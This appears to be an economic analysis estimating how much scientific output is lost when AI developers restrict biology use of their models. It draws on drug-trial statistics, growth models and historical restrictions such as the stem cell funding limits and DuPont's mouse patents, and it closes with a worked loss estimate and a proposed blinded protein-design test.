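Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so better candidates could matter more than faster design. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives rough pass rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety and dose. About 33 percent of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works. Of the drugs that pass phase 2, 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3, a larger comparison with a placebo or another treatment. The next table multiplies these rates, using the midpoint of 27.5 percent for phase 3. The two improvements in the table are hypothetical.

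| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Drugs that pass all three, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rough figures | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6.4 |
| AI designs safer drugs | 90% | 33% | 27.5% | 8.2 |
| AI picks drugs that are more likely to work | 70% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.6 |

Raising the phase 2 success rate to 50 percent would produce about 50 percent more successful drugs, compared with 13 percent more from designing drugs ten times faster. A company would need to put about 10 drugs into trials for each success instead of 16, which would also save a lot of money.

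A loss of this kind reduces the number of successful drugs in the same proportion. If the substitute's candidates are a tenth less likely to pass phase 2 and just as good otherwise, a tenth fewer drugs succeed, so b is 1. But the table is based on the assumption that a gain in one phase leaves the other rates unchanged. A safe but ineffective drug passes phase 1 and then fails phase 2, so AI that only makes drugs safer might add very few successes.

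### Two economic models of AI in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) extends the bottleneck formula from a single project to a research budget. In this model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines (microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI) can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

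For that last factor, Jones mostly uses a harmonic mean, a kind of average that the smallest values dominate. If two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields supports this choice for the typical field, though it measured differences between human team members rather than machines.

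Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, and everything else makes up the other third. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law with p at one third gives only 1.5 because it leaves out the money saved. The laboratory no longer has to pay for those tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the others, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the non-wage tasks, because the rest need things like buildings and particle accelerators, the figure drops to 1.44.

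Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. This table applies Jones's formula to an AI that is infinitely good at every machine task, including the new ones:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

For small changes, b in the model equals the share of the research budget spent on tasks AI performs. If those tasks take 5 percent of a laboratory's budget, losing 10 percent of the AI's productivity slows progress by about 0.5 percent. This is the timetable rule above, applied to budgets.

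Jones assumes that wages and machine prices stay the same and that money moves freely between tasks. The second assumption is unrealistic for a short restriction, since no laboratory can redirect its AI spending to hire and train a technician within a month. The results also describe the initial change in speed, which could fade if discoveries get harder to find as knowledge grows.

Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a way to search through combinations of existing ideas. Thirty ideas can combine in more than a billion ways, and scientists can examine only a few of them, so a tool that points to the promising ones is valuable. In one of their examples, a team looks for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The team has to find a question, an idea, a design and a way to test it. Its productivity at these four stages multiplies, so a gain of 20 percent at every stage would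 double the output.

In this model, doubling productivity at one stage doubles the output of the whole process, so b is 1. Jones's model would give a far smaller gain. The two are easier to reconcile if the stages in Agrawal and colleagues' model represent chances of success, which multiply like the pass rates in clinical trials. Their model is then the better guide when a restriction leads scientists to worse designs, and Jones's is better when the restriction only slows them down.

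Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment will remain necessary at some stages for about ten years, especially where data are scarce. They don't rule out that AI will acquire this judgment. If it does, their model would understate what scientists lose when their AI is restricted.

Both models imply that b varies a lot between fields. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that software developers can test their work on a computer too, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without any physical work. Mathematics is similar, because nearly all of the work is thinking and a computer can check a finished proof. A mathematician who loses half of an AI model's speed could therefore lose close to half of the results, whereas a drug company would lose very few.

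### What AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These three had gone furthest among the drugs that people commonly credit to AI:

| Drug and disease | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
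| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Proposed the target and the molecule | Phase 3 | Main results around October 2029 |

Zasocitinib, a pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has strong results. Its two main trials had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, 33.4 and 25.2 percent of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with about 1 percent on a placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*). In another trial, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*).

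It is less clear how much AI contributed to this success. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, does not describe the compound, which dates from 2020, as the "first AI-approved drug". The protein was also a known target, and deucravacitinib had been on sale since 2022.

The term "AI-discovered drug" has no agreed definition. It can mean that AI found the target, designed the molecule or predicted how it would behave in the body. A broad definition counts more drugs as AI successes, but AI contributed less to each one. Estimating b depends less on the label than on which step AI changed and what chemists would have done at that step without it.

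Rentosertib has a better claim to the label. According to the paper on its phase 2a trial, generative AI produced both the molecule and the choice of target, a protein called TNIK. The trial gave 71 patients one of several doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. This is promising for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, but the groups averaged no more than about 24 patients each, so a few unusual patients could change the result a lot.

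Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The company plans to treat about 320 patients in China for a year each, and the main results are about three years away. The drug is already designed, so a faster design tool can no longer make it arrive sooner.

Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS, from the company Verge Genomics, that never got beyond an early trial. It also reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so the early results suggest that AI helps chemists design molecules the body tolerates, but they don't show that it helps chemists choose drugs that work.

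Few AI drugs have reached trials, so any success rate for later phases is very uncertain. For example, if ten had finished phase 2 and four had passed, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. That range includes both the FDA's 33 percent for drugs in general and the 50 percent in the earlier table, so it is too early to say whether AI raises the success rate, which is the effect that would matter most.

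All three drugs in the table entered human trials before Anthropic's restrictions of June 2026, so they are also weak evidence about how much science is lost because of those restrictions. Most drugs that scientists design with help from today's general models will not have phase 3 results until the 2030s.

### Will AI compress decades of biology into years?

The leaders of AI companies expect a much larger effect on medicine. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicts that powerful AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. They also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who says AI could perhaps cut the average time to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues note that both men know the technology well but benefit from optimism when they raise money.

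Ten years is roughly how long it takes to develop a drug, including trials. If Hassabis means only the design work, his forecast could come true and the 12-year drug in the earlier example would still take about 10.5 years. If he means the whole process, trials would also have to shrink to weeks, which is impossible for a disease like lung scarring, where doctors need months to see whether a drug works.

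Amodei's forecast is harder to dismiss because it concerns total progress, not the time each drug takes. Ten times as many projects running side by side would produce ten times as many results, even if none of them finished sooner. But all those projects would need money, laboratories and patients. Amodei accepts that other factors limit progress when intelligence is plentiful, and the disagreement is largely about how much they limit it. In Jones's model, however capable AI is, progress cannot become ten times as fast unless AI takes over more than half of the research tasks that people do now.

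Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI can currently do little to shorten research projects. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months. Recruiting patients takes years, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and ethics committees and university lawyers add more delay. AI currently speeds up almost none of this. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, making them 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent of the total. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes the related argument that new ideas still face barriers to implementation across the economy.

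Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the reorganised laboratory rather than the AI.

This is a good explanation of why most laboratories haven't sped up yet, but it also shows that a company can remove bottlenecks when it has a reason to. Fast design gives companies that reason, because there is little point in having vets on standby if the next molecule is a year away. Once the bottlenecks are removed, a restriction would do more harm, because the work that depends on AI would be a larger share of each project. If developing hypotheses takes 5 weeks of a 100-week project and a laboratory does the other 95 weeks of work five times as fast, the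 project takes 24 weeks and the share that depends on AI rises from 5 to 21 percent.

Blekhman's calculation also counts only the time AI saves. If AI helped scientists choose better hypotheses, they would avoid some failed projects entirely, which would save far more time than cutting 5 percent from each one. If better hypotheses raised the share of a laboratory's projects that succeed from half to two thirds, the laboratory would get a third more results from the same mice, grants and ethics approvals. Experimental evidence that AI improves hypotheses is still limited to a few cases, such as Co-Scientist's liver drugs, so this is a reason to doubt Blekhman's upper limit rather than evidence of a large gain.

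Sceptics often cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely in that period, so his estimate is very weak evidence about AI's effect on research.

In drug development, Blekhman's view seems more accurate for a restriction that lasts months, because few laboratories will reorganize in that time and most delays will be the same with or without the model. Over a decade, the answer depends much more on whether funders, universities and regulators change how they work. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, and compares it to computers, which companies bought for years before productivity rose in the late 1990s.

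Even a modest speed-up would make a large difference over a long period. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than about 15 times.

### Putting a value on the results

To express the loss in money, an analyst needs V, the yearly value of research. Economists call the benefit to society per dollar of research spending the social return. One way to estimate this return is to imagine the world stopping all research and development for a year. If research is the source of productivity growth, the economy would miss a year of growth and remain permanently smaller by that amount.

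Jones's figures are enough for a rough calculation. Productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year, and research and development costs about 3 percent of the economy. Future income is worth less than income today, and economists often allow for this with a discount rate of around 5 percent a year. An economy that is 1.8 percent smaller forever then loses 1.8/0.05, or 36 percent of one year's income. It saves 3 percent by not doing the research, so each dollar of research is worth about $12. This figure changes a lot with the assumptions:

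| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Research causes all productivity growth, with immediate benefits | $12 |
| The same, with a discount rate of 3 percent | $20 |
| Research causes half of productivity growth | $6 |
| Research causes half, and the benefits start ten years later | $3.70 |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is unreasonable. All four estimates leave out health benefits that don't show up in productivity, such as longer lives for retired people. They are also averages over all research, so if scientists respond to a restriction by dropping their least promising projects, the value per dollar of the lost research could be far below average.

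For a single medicine, it is more natural to estimate how much health patients lose from a year's delay. Health economists measure this in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, and assign each a dollar value. For every 100 patients who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, about 23 more would have completely clear skin. If 100,000 patients would have switched, and clear skin adds 0.1 quality-adjusted life years per patient each year (both figures are invented), delaying zasocitinib by a year would lose about 2,300 quality-adjusted life years. At $100,000 each, that loss is worth about $230 million. If clear skin adds only 0.03, the loss is worth about $70 million.

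Sales figures are easier to find, but they don't measure what society loses when a drug is delayed. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) mentions predictions that zasocitinib's sales could eventually reach $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Much of that money would come from patients who switch from other drugs, so the figure would greatly overstate that loss. Sales forecasts are also unreliable. Bristol Myers Squibb expected deucravacitinib to become a blockbuster, which usually means sales of over $1 billion a year, but its sales were only $291 million in 2025.

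The harm from a delay also depends on which other treatments patients can get. Icotyde, which the FDA recently approved, also beat deucravacitinib in a phase 3 trial, according to Fierce Biotech. A delay to zasocitinib might do very little harm to patients who could take Icotyde while they waited.

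## What earlier limits on research tools cost science

Researchers have measured the effects of older restrictions on using cells, microbes, mice and genes more carefully than anyone has yet measured those of an AI restriction. A fall in published research already reflects how many scientists wanted the tool, how much of their use the restriction blocked, how good their substitutes were and how much of the damage reached finished papers. An analyst can therefore use that percentage fall instead of guessing u, e, g and b separately.

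The best of these studies are difference-in-differences comparisons. They compare a research input whose availability changed suddenly on a known date with a similar input whose availability did not, and measure how much research built on each before and after that date. Scientists who use a new mouse or cell line normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations to that paper show roughly how much research followed.

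### Human embryonic stem cells

In 1998 a University of Wisconsin laboratory isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. (A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing, so laboratories can share it.) Most of the permitted lines were poor candidates for treatments because mouse cells had contaminated them. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money if they kept that research physically separate from federally funded work.

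In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 early stem cell papers and 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that US scientists pioneered at about the same time. In 2001, American research building on the stem cell papers was 51 percent lower than the comparison predicts. It was 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap for the year was no longer statistically significant.

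The 2001 figure is odd because a paper takes six months to a year to appear, and Bush didn't announce the policy until August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem cell grant applications on hold. That is plausible, but it means the policy can't explain the whole effect.

Scientists recovered by finding other funders and collaborators. Harvard's stem cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Output from the top 25 American universities was about 33 percent lower on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. Output from other American institutions was 46 percent lower and recovered only in part.

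Later work found a much smaller effect. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) identified 1,847 papers about the cells themselves up to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference, and the paper concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. But equal shares over a decade are weak evidence of no effect, because the cells were first isolated in the United States, which might otherwise have had a larger share of stem cell research.

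The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers worldwide in the first five years after the discovery, so the worst years of the policy barely affect the decade's total. They also found an early lag in the United States. Both studies would be consistent with a 59 percent loss while the field was tiny, followed by a recovery as it grew.

Results also depend on how the field is defined. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, searched by keyword and found that the American share of stem cell papers rose after 2001, from 22 to 30 percent, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47 to 39 percent. This points in the opposite direction from Furman and colleagues' result, although the early stem cell share is based on very few papers.

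Moon and Cho did find a loss in the work the policy targeted. The American share of papers on deriving new cell lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005, while the American share of research on how the cells develop rose from 25 to 31.6 percent. The numbers are small, and the percentages for deriving new lines would fit 2 papers out of 8 in the first period and 5 out of 36 in the second. Still, one would expect this sort of narrowing if scientists moved to questions they could answer with the permitted lines. American scientists' reliance on a few old lines is weaker evidence of narrowing, because *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* notes that scientists outside the United States mostly used the same ones.

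A count of papers also leaves out the money spent on the recovery. American states provided $250 million for this research in 2007 alone, and some laboratories had to duplicate their facilities. A field that needs a larger budget to return to its old output has still lost something. However, the loss to science is smaller than the loss to the United States, because some of the missing work probably happened in countries with fewer restrictions, such as Israel and South Korea.

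### Anthrax and Ebola

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people soon afterwards, Congress passed two laws on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register the pathogens they held, and the government vetted everyone who handled them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports a comparison by Dias and colleagues of research on two regulated microbes with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover.

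| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues report a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research on regulated microbes. But the cost of research on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also rose, by about half. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola research would have risen by the same proportion without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

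Even the smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the government spent far more on research into these microbes after 2001 and the number of papers rose. If a field's funding rises tenfold and its papers only double, papers per dollar fall by 80 percent even if no new rules are introduced. Morse adds that the type of research may have changed, that laboratory animals became more expensive, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. These objections are reasonable, although Morse worked for the agency that helps enforce the rules and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version.

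Surveys from 2004 and 2005 give some direct evidence that the rules hindered research. About 40 percent of researchers in the field said they had spent research money on the required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. New scientists joined the field after the laws passed, but many soon left. The comparison uses one average for the years before 2002 and another for the years after, so it cannot show whether the extra cost faded as laboratories got used to the rules.

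### Celera's genes

Around 2000, a company called Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. According to Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Celera held intellectual property on the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. Williams estimates that this reduced later scientific research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, compared with what would have followed if those genes had always been in the public domain.

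Celera's genes might have attracted less research anyway, for example if the public project started with the most interesting ones. Williams got similar results with several methods, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Most surprisingly, the effect outlasted the restriction. One plausible reason is that laboratories that began with a freely available gene built up data and expertise on it, so they had little reason to switch when Celera's genes became free too. The formula for L would leave out most of such a loss, because T includes only the years while the restriction is in force. If a two-year restriction cut research by 25 percent for ten years, setting T to two would capture only a fifth of the loss.

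For stem cells, the formula would instead overstate the loss. The policy lasted about seven and a half years, and a 59 percent loss throughout would add up to 4.4 years of American research building on the early papers. The shortfalls that Furman and colleagues measured from 2002 to 2007 add up to only 2.3 years, because scientists adapted while the policy was still in force.

### DuPont's mice

The fourth case is a restriction that ended. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists study what a gene does in one organ, and OncoMice develop cancer. DuPont put strict conditions on academic use of both until it signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The Cre-lox agreement came more than a year before the one on OncoMice, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.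 Under the agreements, academics could use the mice without paying royalties, and DuPont gave up its claims to their discoveries.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a mouse. About 10 percent of the mice came under the agreements. The comparison group included "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. A patent covered that technology too, but its owner never enforced it against academics (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*). The two groups therefore differed in whether a patent hindered scientists, which is more relevant to this report than whether a patent existed.

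After the agreements, research using DuPont's mice increased significantly. Most of the extra citations came from scientists and institutions that had never cited the mouse before. The papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had many keywords not previously linked to that mouse. Part of this variety comes simply from having more papers, since each one is another chance for a new keyword. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues, also reports that scientists created no fewer new mice once access was open.

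Citations may exaggerate the increase. Furman and colleagues mention that some mouse researchers ignored DuPont's terms. If those researchers also avoided citing the mice, some of the later growth came from people who could now be open about what they were using.

The study indirectly suggests that DuPont's conditions mostly kept out newcomers. A survey of people who already used the mice would have missed those newcomers. Usage records for a restricted AI model likewise miss the people the restrictions keep out.

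### Comparing the sizes

| Restriction | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US funding limits on stem cells | 59% less follow-on research at first, then 29%; no significant effect in a later study | Mostly gone by 2007, before the policy ended |
| US rules on pathogens | 1.5 to 3.7 times the cost per paper, after adjusting for *Klebsiella* | Unknown |
| Celera's property on genes | 20–30% less research and product development | Longer than the restriction |
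| DuPont's limits on mice | Significantly more research once they ended, mostly by newcomers | Unknown |

These figures measure different things, so their average would mean very little. The stem cell result compares one country with the rest of the world, the pathogen result depends on budgets, and the Celera result compares one set of genes with another. They are also relative, like the AlphaFold2 estimates. For example, if everyone who avoided a Celera gene did equally good work on another gene, science as a whole lost nothing.

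### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The biggest difference from these earlier cases is that AI models have better substitutes, which reduces the loss from restricting them. A scientist who needed a Cre-lox mouse could not do the same experiment with an ordinary mouse, and stem cell researchers needed about three years to start catching up. A biologist can switch AI models within minutes, and Opus 5 closed most of the gap to Mythos 5 on short tasks. The loss for reading, coding and short analyses should therefore be well below Celera's 20 to 30 percent. The older cases are a better guide to long projects that only the restricted model can do.

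Scientists without an AI model can usually do the same work more slowly, whereas stem cell experiments are impossible without the cells. This too makes the loss from restricting AI models smaller, except for projects that nobody would attempt by hand.

Stem cell researchers could adapt to restrictions by working with colleagues in countries that had looser rules. Foreign partners do not help much with AI restrictions when a safety classifier screens every request wherever it comes from, which makes the loss larger. A partner with verified access could still help, but only if the developer's terms allow it.

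AI models are used in many more fields than any mouse or cell line, which makes the total loss from restricting them larger even if the percentage is small. Losing 1 percent of a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year means 1,000 fewer papers, while losing 59 percent of a field that publishes 50 means about 30 fewer. The biology and chemistry blocks of 2026 covered far more research than restrictions on any mouse or cell line did.

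This breadth also makes the loss harder to measure. Furman and colleagues warn that their method suits policies aimed at a particular line of research and works poorly for policies that affect knowledge production in general. The biology block on Fable 5 has a clear starting date, 9 June 2026, and an economist could compare topics whose vocabulary sets off the classifier with similar topics whose vocabulary doesn't. But while papers on embryonic stem cells almost always cite an early paper on the subject, scientists often use AI tools without citing them, as they probably did with AlphaFold2. An economist would therefore have to count all the papers on each topic. Most of those papers owe nothing to the restricted model, so even a large effect on its would-be users could be too diluted to detect.

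The loss from restricting any one AI model is smaller because models are replaced quickly. A human gene is the same twenty years later, so research on unrestricted genes can keep its early lead. A restricted AI model, however, may be out of date within six months, and a laboratory that waits can start again with a better one. But if developers block biology on each new model in turn, scientists face one long restriction, and an estimate that treats each model separately will be too low. Scientists may also never return to a project they drop during a short block, as seems to have happened with some of Celera's genes.

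Verified access resembles the pathogen rules, since both let approved scientists carry on after some paperwork. It should be less expensive, because laboratories don't have to build secure rooms or keep an inventory of samples. However, the mouse study gives a reason to expect a larger loss than the number of applications suggests. Newcomers did most of the extra research after DuPont's restrictions ended. Established laboratories will apply for access because they know what they want the model for, but a physicist with a first idea about proteins probably won't.

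## Estimating the loss from one restriction: a worked example

Since June 2026, Anthropic has blocked professional biology in its Claude Fable models and sent research questions to weaker Opus models instead. Economists counted the research prevented by restrictions on stem cells and engineered mice years later, but it is too early to do that for this block. An estimate made now has to multiply the factors in L = V × u × e × g × b × T, some of which are guesses. T is one year, which assumes that Anthropic keeps the block until June 2027.

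### How uncertainty multiplies

A first attempt might use round numbers and a field whose research is worth $100 billion a year:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, share of the work that would use Fable | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| e, share of that use which Anthropic blocks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| g, productivity lost relative to the best substitute | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b, pass-through to finished results | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
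| Loss in one year | $1 million | $360 million | $19.2 billion |

The high estimate is 19,200 times the low one, but each requires all four factors to be extreme in the same direction. If each factor has a 5 percent chance of falling below its low value, and the factors are independent, the chance that all four are that low is 1 in 160,000.

A more realistic range allows for errors that partly cancel out. Because the factors multiply, the calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The ranges are 6-fold for u, 8-fold each for e and b, and 50-fold for g, with base-10 logarithms of 0.78, 0.90, 0.90 and 1.70. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.26, so the realistic range is 10^2.26, or about 180-fold. The square for g is 56 percent of the sum, so g contributes more uncertainty than the other three factors combined.

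### Values with more evidence behind them

The blocked share, e, is the best documented factor. Fable blocked nearly all professional biology over the summer, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the strong biology safeguards remained in November. But biologists also want help with code and statistics, and some laboratories have verified access, so values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 seem reasonable. The low value is a guess, but e can't be more than 1.

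The evidence for u is poor. The nearest figure comes from mathematics, where authors disclosed substantive use of AI in 14 percent of a sample of preprints in August 2026. That figure covers every AI model and a field with no laboratory work, and some authors may not have disclosed their use. Anthropic's 10,000 subscriptions for scientists show that it expects demand, but not what share of biology would use Fable. The values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4 for u are guesses.

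The scores on Terminal-Bench-Science show how quickly the estimate of g changes. The next table treats the percentage of tasks solved as if it were output.

| Models compared | More restricted model | Opus model | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 24.7% | 29.0% | −17% |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | 52.6% | 29.0% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 52.6% | 58.7% | −12% |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | 58.7% | 22% |

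All four comparisons use models released within about five months of each other. The two negative values could be due to chance, since Anthropic gives a standard error of about 4 points for each model it tested in the first two rows. The first three rows also understate the restricted model's ability, because Anthropic tested Fable with its safeguards on and Opus completed any biology tasks that triggered them.

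Opus may not be the best substitute either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 percent on the same benchmark, which would make g about 10 percent in November for a scientist whose questions Astra answers. On protein design, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 implies a g of only 3 percent. These figures suggest low, middle and high values for g of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.45. These values are better than guesses, but a laboratory that has to use a model that solves 45 percent fewer test problems will not necessarily lose 45 percent of its output. The true g could also be zero, which a calculation with logarithms can't include.

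For drug development, the pass-through, b, is about 0.03 to 0.125 if the model only saves design time, and close to 1 if it helps scientists choose better drugs. Basic research has no clinical trials, but its experiments are still slow. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically carry out as "a significant constraint". The example uses values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 for b. The middle value would suit a project in which the blocked steps take a fifth of the time.

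| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Share of the uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 22% | Guesswork |
| e | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2% | Anthropic's description of the block |
| g | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 37% | Benchmarks |
| b | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 39% | Timetables and a guess about better decisions |

Multiplying the middle values gives 0.0024, so a year of the block would set the field back by 0.24 percent of a year's output, or about 21 hours. Combining the ranges as before gives roughly 2 hours to 9 days, about an 86-fold range. This is half as wide as the first range, mainly because the benchmarks, if they can be trusted, rule out some of the more extreme values of g.

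Converting this into money requires V. If the affected research costs $100 billion a year (a round number that readers can scale), and each dollar spent on it is worth $6 to society, with a range of $3.70 to $20, then V is $600 billion, with a range of $370 billion to $2 trillion. The middle estimate of the loss is about $1.4 billion, and the range is roughly $150 million to $19 billion. The first attempt gave a lower middle estimate because it treated the $100 billion as the value of the research instead of its cost.

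Measuring e perfectly would narrow the 86-fold span only to 81-fold. Measuring g perfectly would narrow it to 34-fold, measuring b would narrow it to 33-fold, and measuring both would narrow it to 9-fold. A developer could publish e now from its own records, but measuring g and b would require experiments or years of observation.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't. A model that can run a whole project overnight may have a large g because no substitute can do the same, and a large b because the project wouldn't happen otherwise. If g and b always rise and fall together, the span grows from 86-fold to about 370-fold.

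The middle estimate would also be too low. If half the blocked work is routine, with a g of 0.02 and a b of 0.1, and half is ambitious, with a g of 0.4 and a b of 0.7, then the average g is 0.21 and the average b is 0.4. Their product is 0.084. Multiplying g by b for each half and then averaging the results gives 0.141, two thirds more.

The loss in any single year is unpredictable because great discoveries are rare. If a field makes five great discoveries a year and loses 0.24 percent of them, it loses one about every 83 years. In most years the loss would therefore be smaller than L, and in an occasional year it would be far larger. L would be right on average if the model helped equally with great and ordinary discoveries. If it helps more with the great ones, for example by proposing ideas that nobody else would test, L is too low. A year or two of data would include too few great discoveries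 to show whether it does.

Accounting for bad output could lower the estimated loss. A model's plausible but false hypotheses can waste other scientists' time, and the formula leaves out that cost. If Fable would have produced $1.4 billion of useful research but cost other scientists $400 million in wasted work, blocking it would cause a net loss of $1 billion. But Opus makes mistakes too, and if it makes more than Fable, the block increases the wasted work and the true loss is above $1.4 billion.

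The loss can also continue after the restriction ends, as it did with Celera's genes. If a quarter of the first year's loss recurred in each of the next nine years, the total would be 3.25 times L. The loss seems less likely to last that long when the restriction is on an AI model, because a better model will soon replace it.

Finally, some benefits of a restricted model reach people who can't use it. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times as fast on average, and Anthropic is releasing the improved code to everyone. A protein designer without access to Mythos can therefore still benefit from work like this, which makes the loss smaller than the formula suggests.

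### A blinded test of Mythos against Opus

The most direct way to measure g is to give scientists real projects and randomly assign them the restricted model or its fallback, without telling them which they have. Protein design is a good place to start because a laboratory can check whether a designed protein binds to its target. Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio, which runs protein design competitions, are sponsoring a contest that includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. An experiment of that size could produce a useful estimate of g for protein design.

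In such an experiment, vetted teams would design proteins for the same targets with both models, in random order. Suppose that half of the designs made with Mythos bind, close to the rate that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets. If g is 10 percent, 45 percent of the designs made with Opus will bind. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of designs needed from each model is:

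n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That makes about 3,120 laboratory tests in total, well within the contest's capacity. Detecting a g of only 2 percent would take about 39,000 designs from each model, but a loss that small would matter much less.

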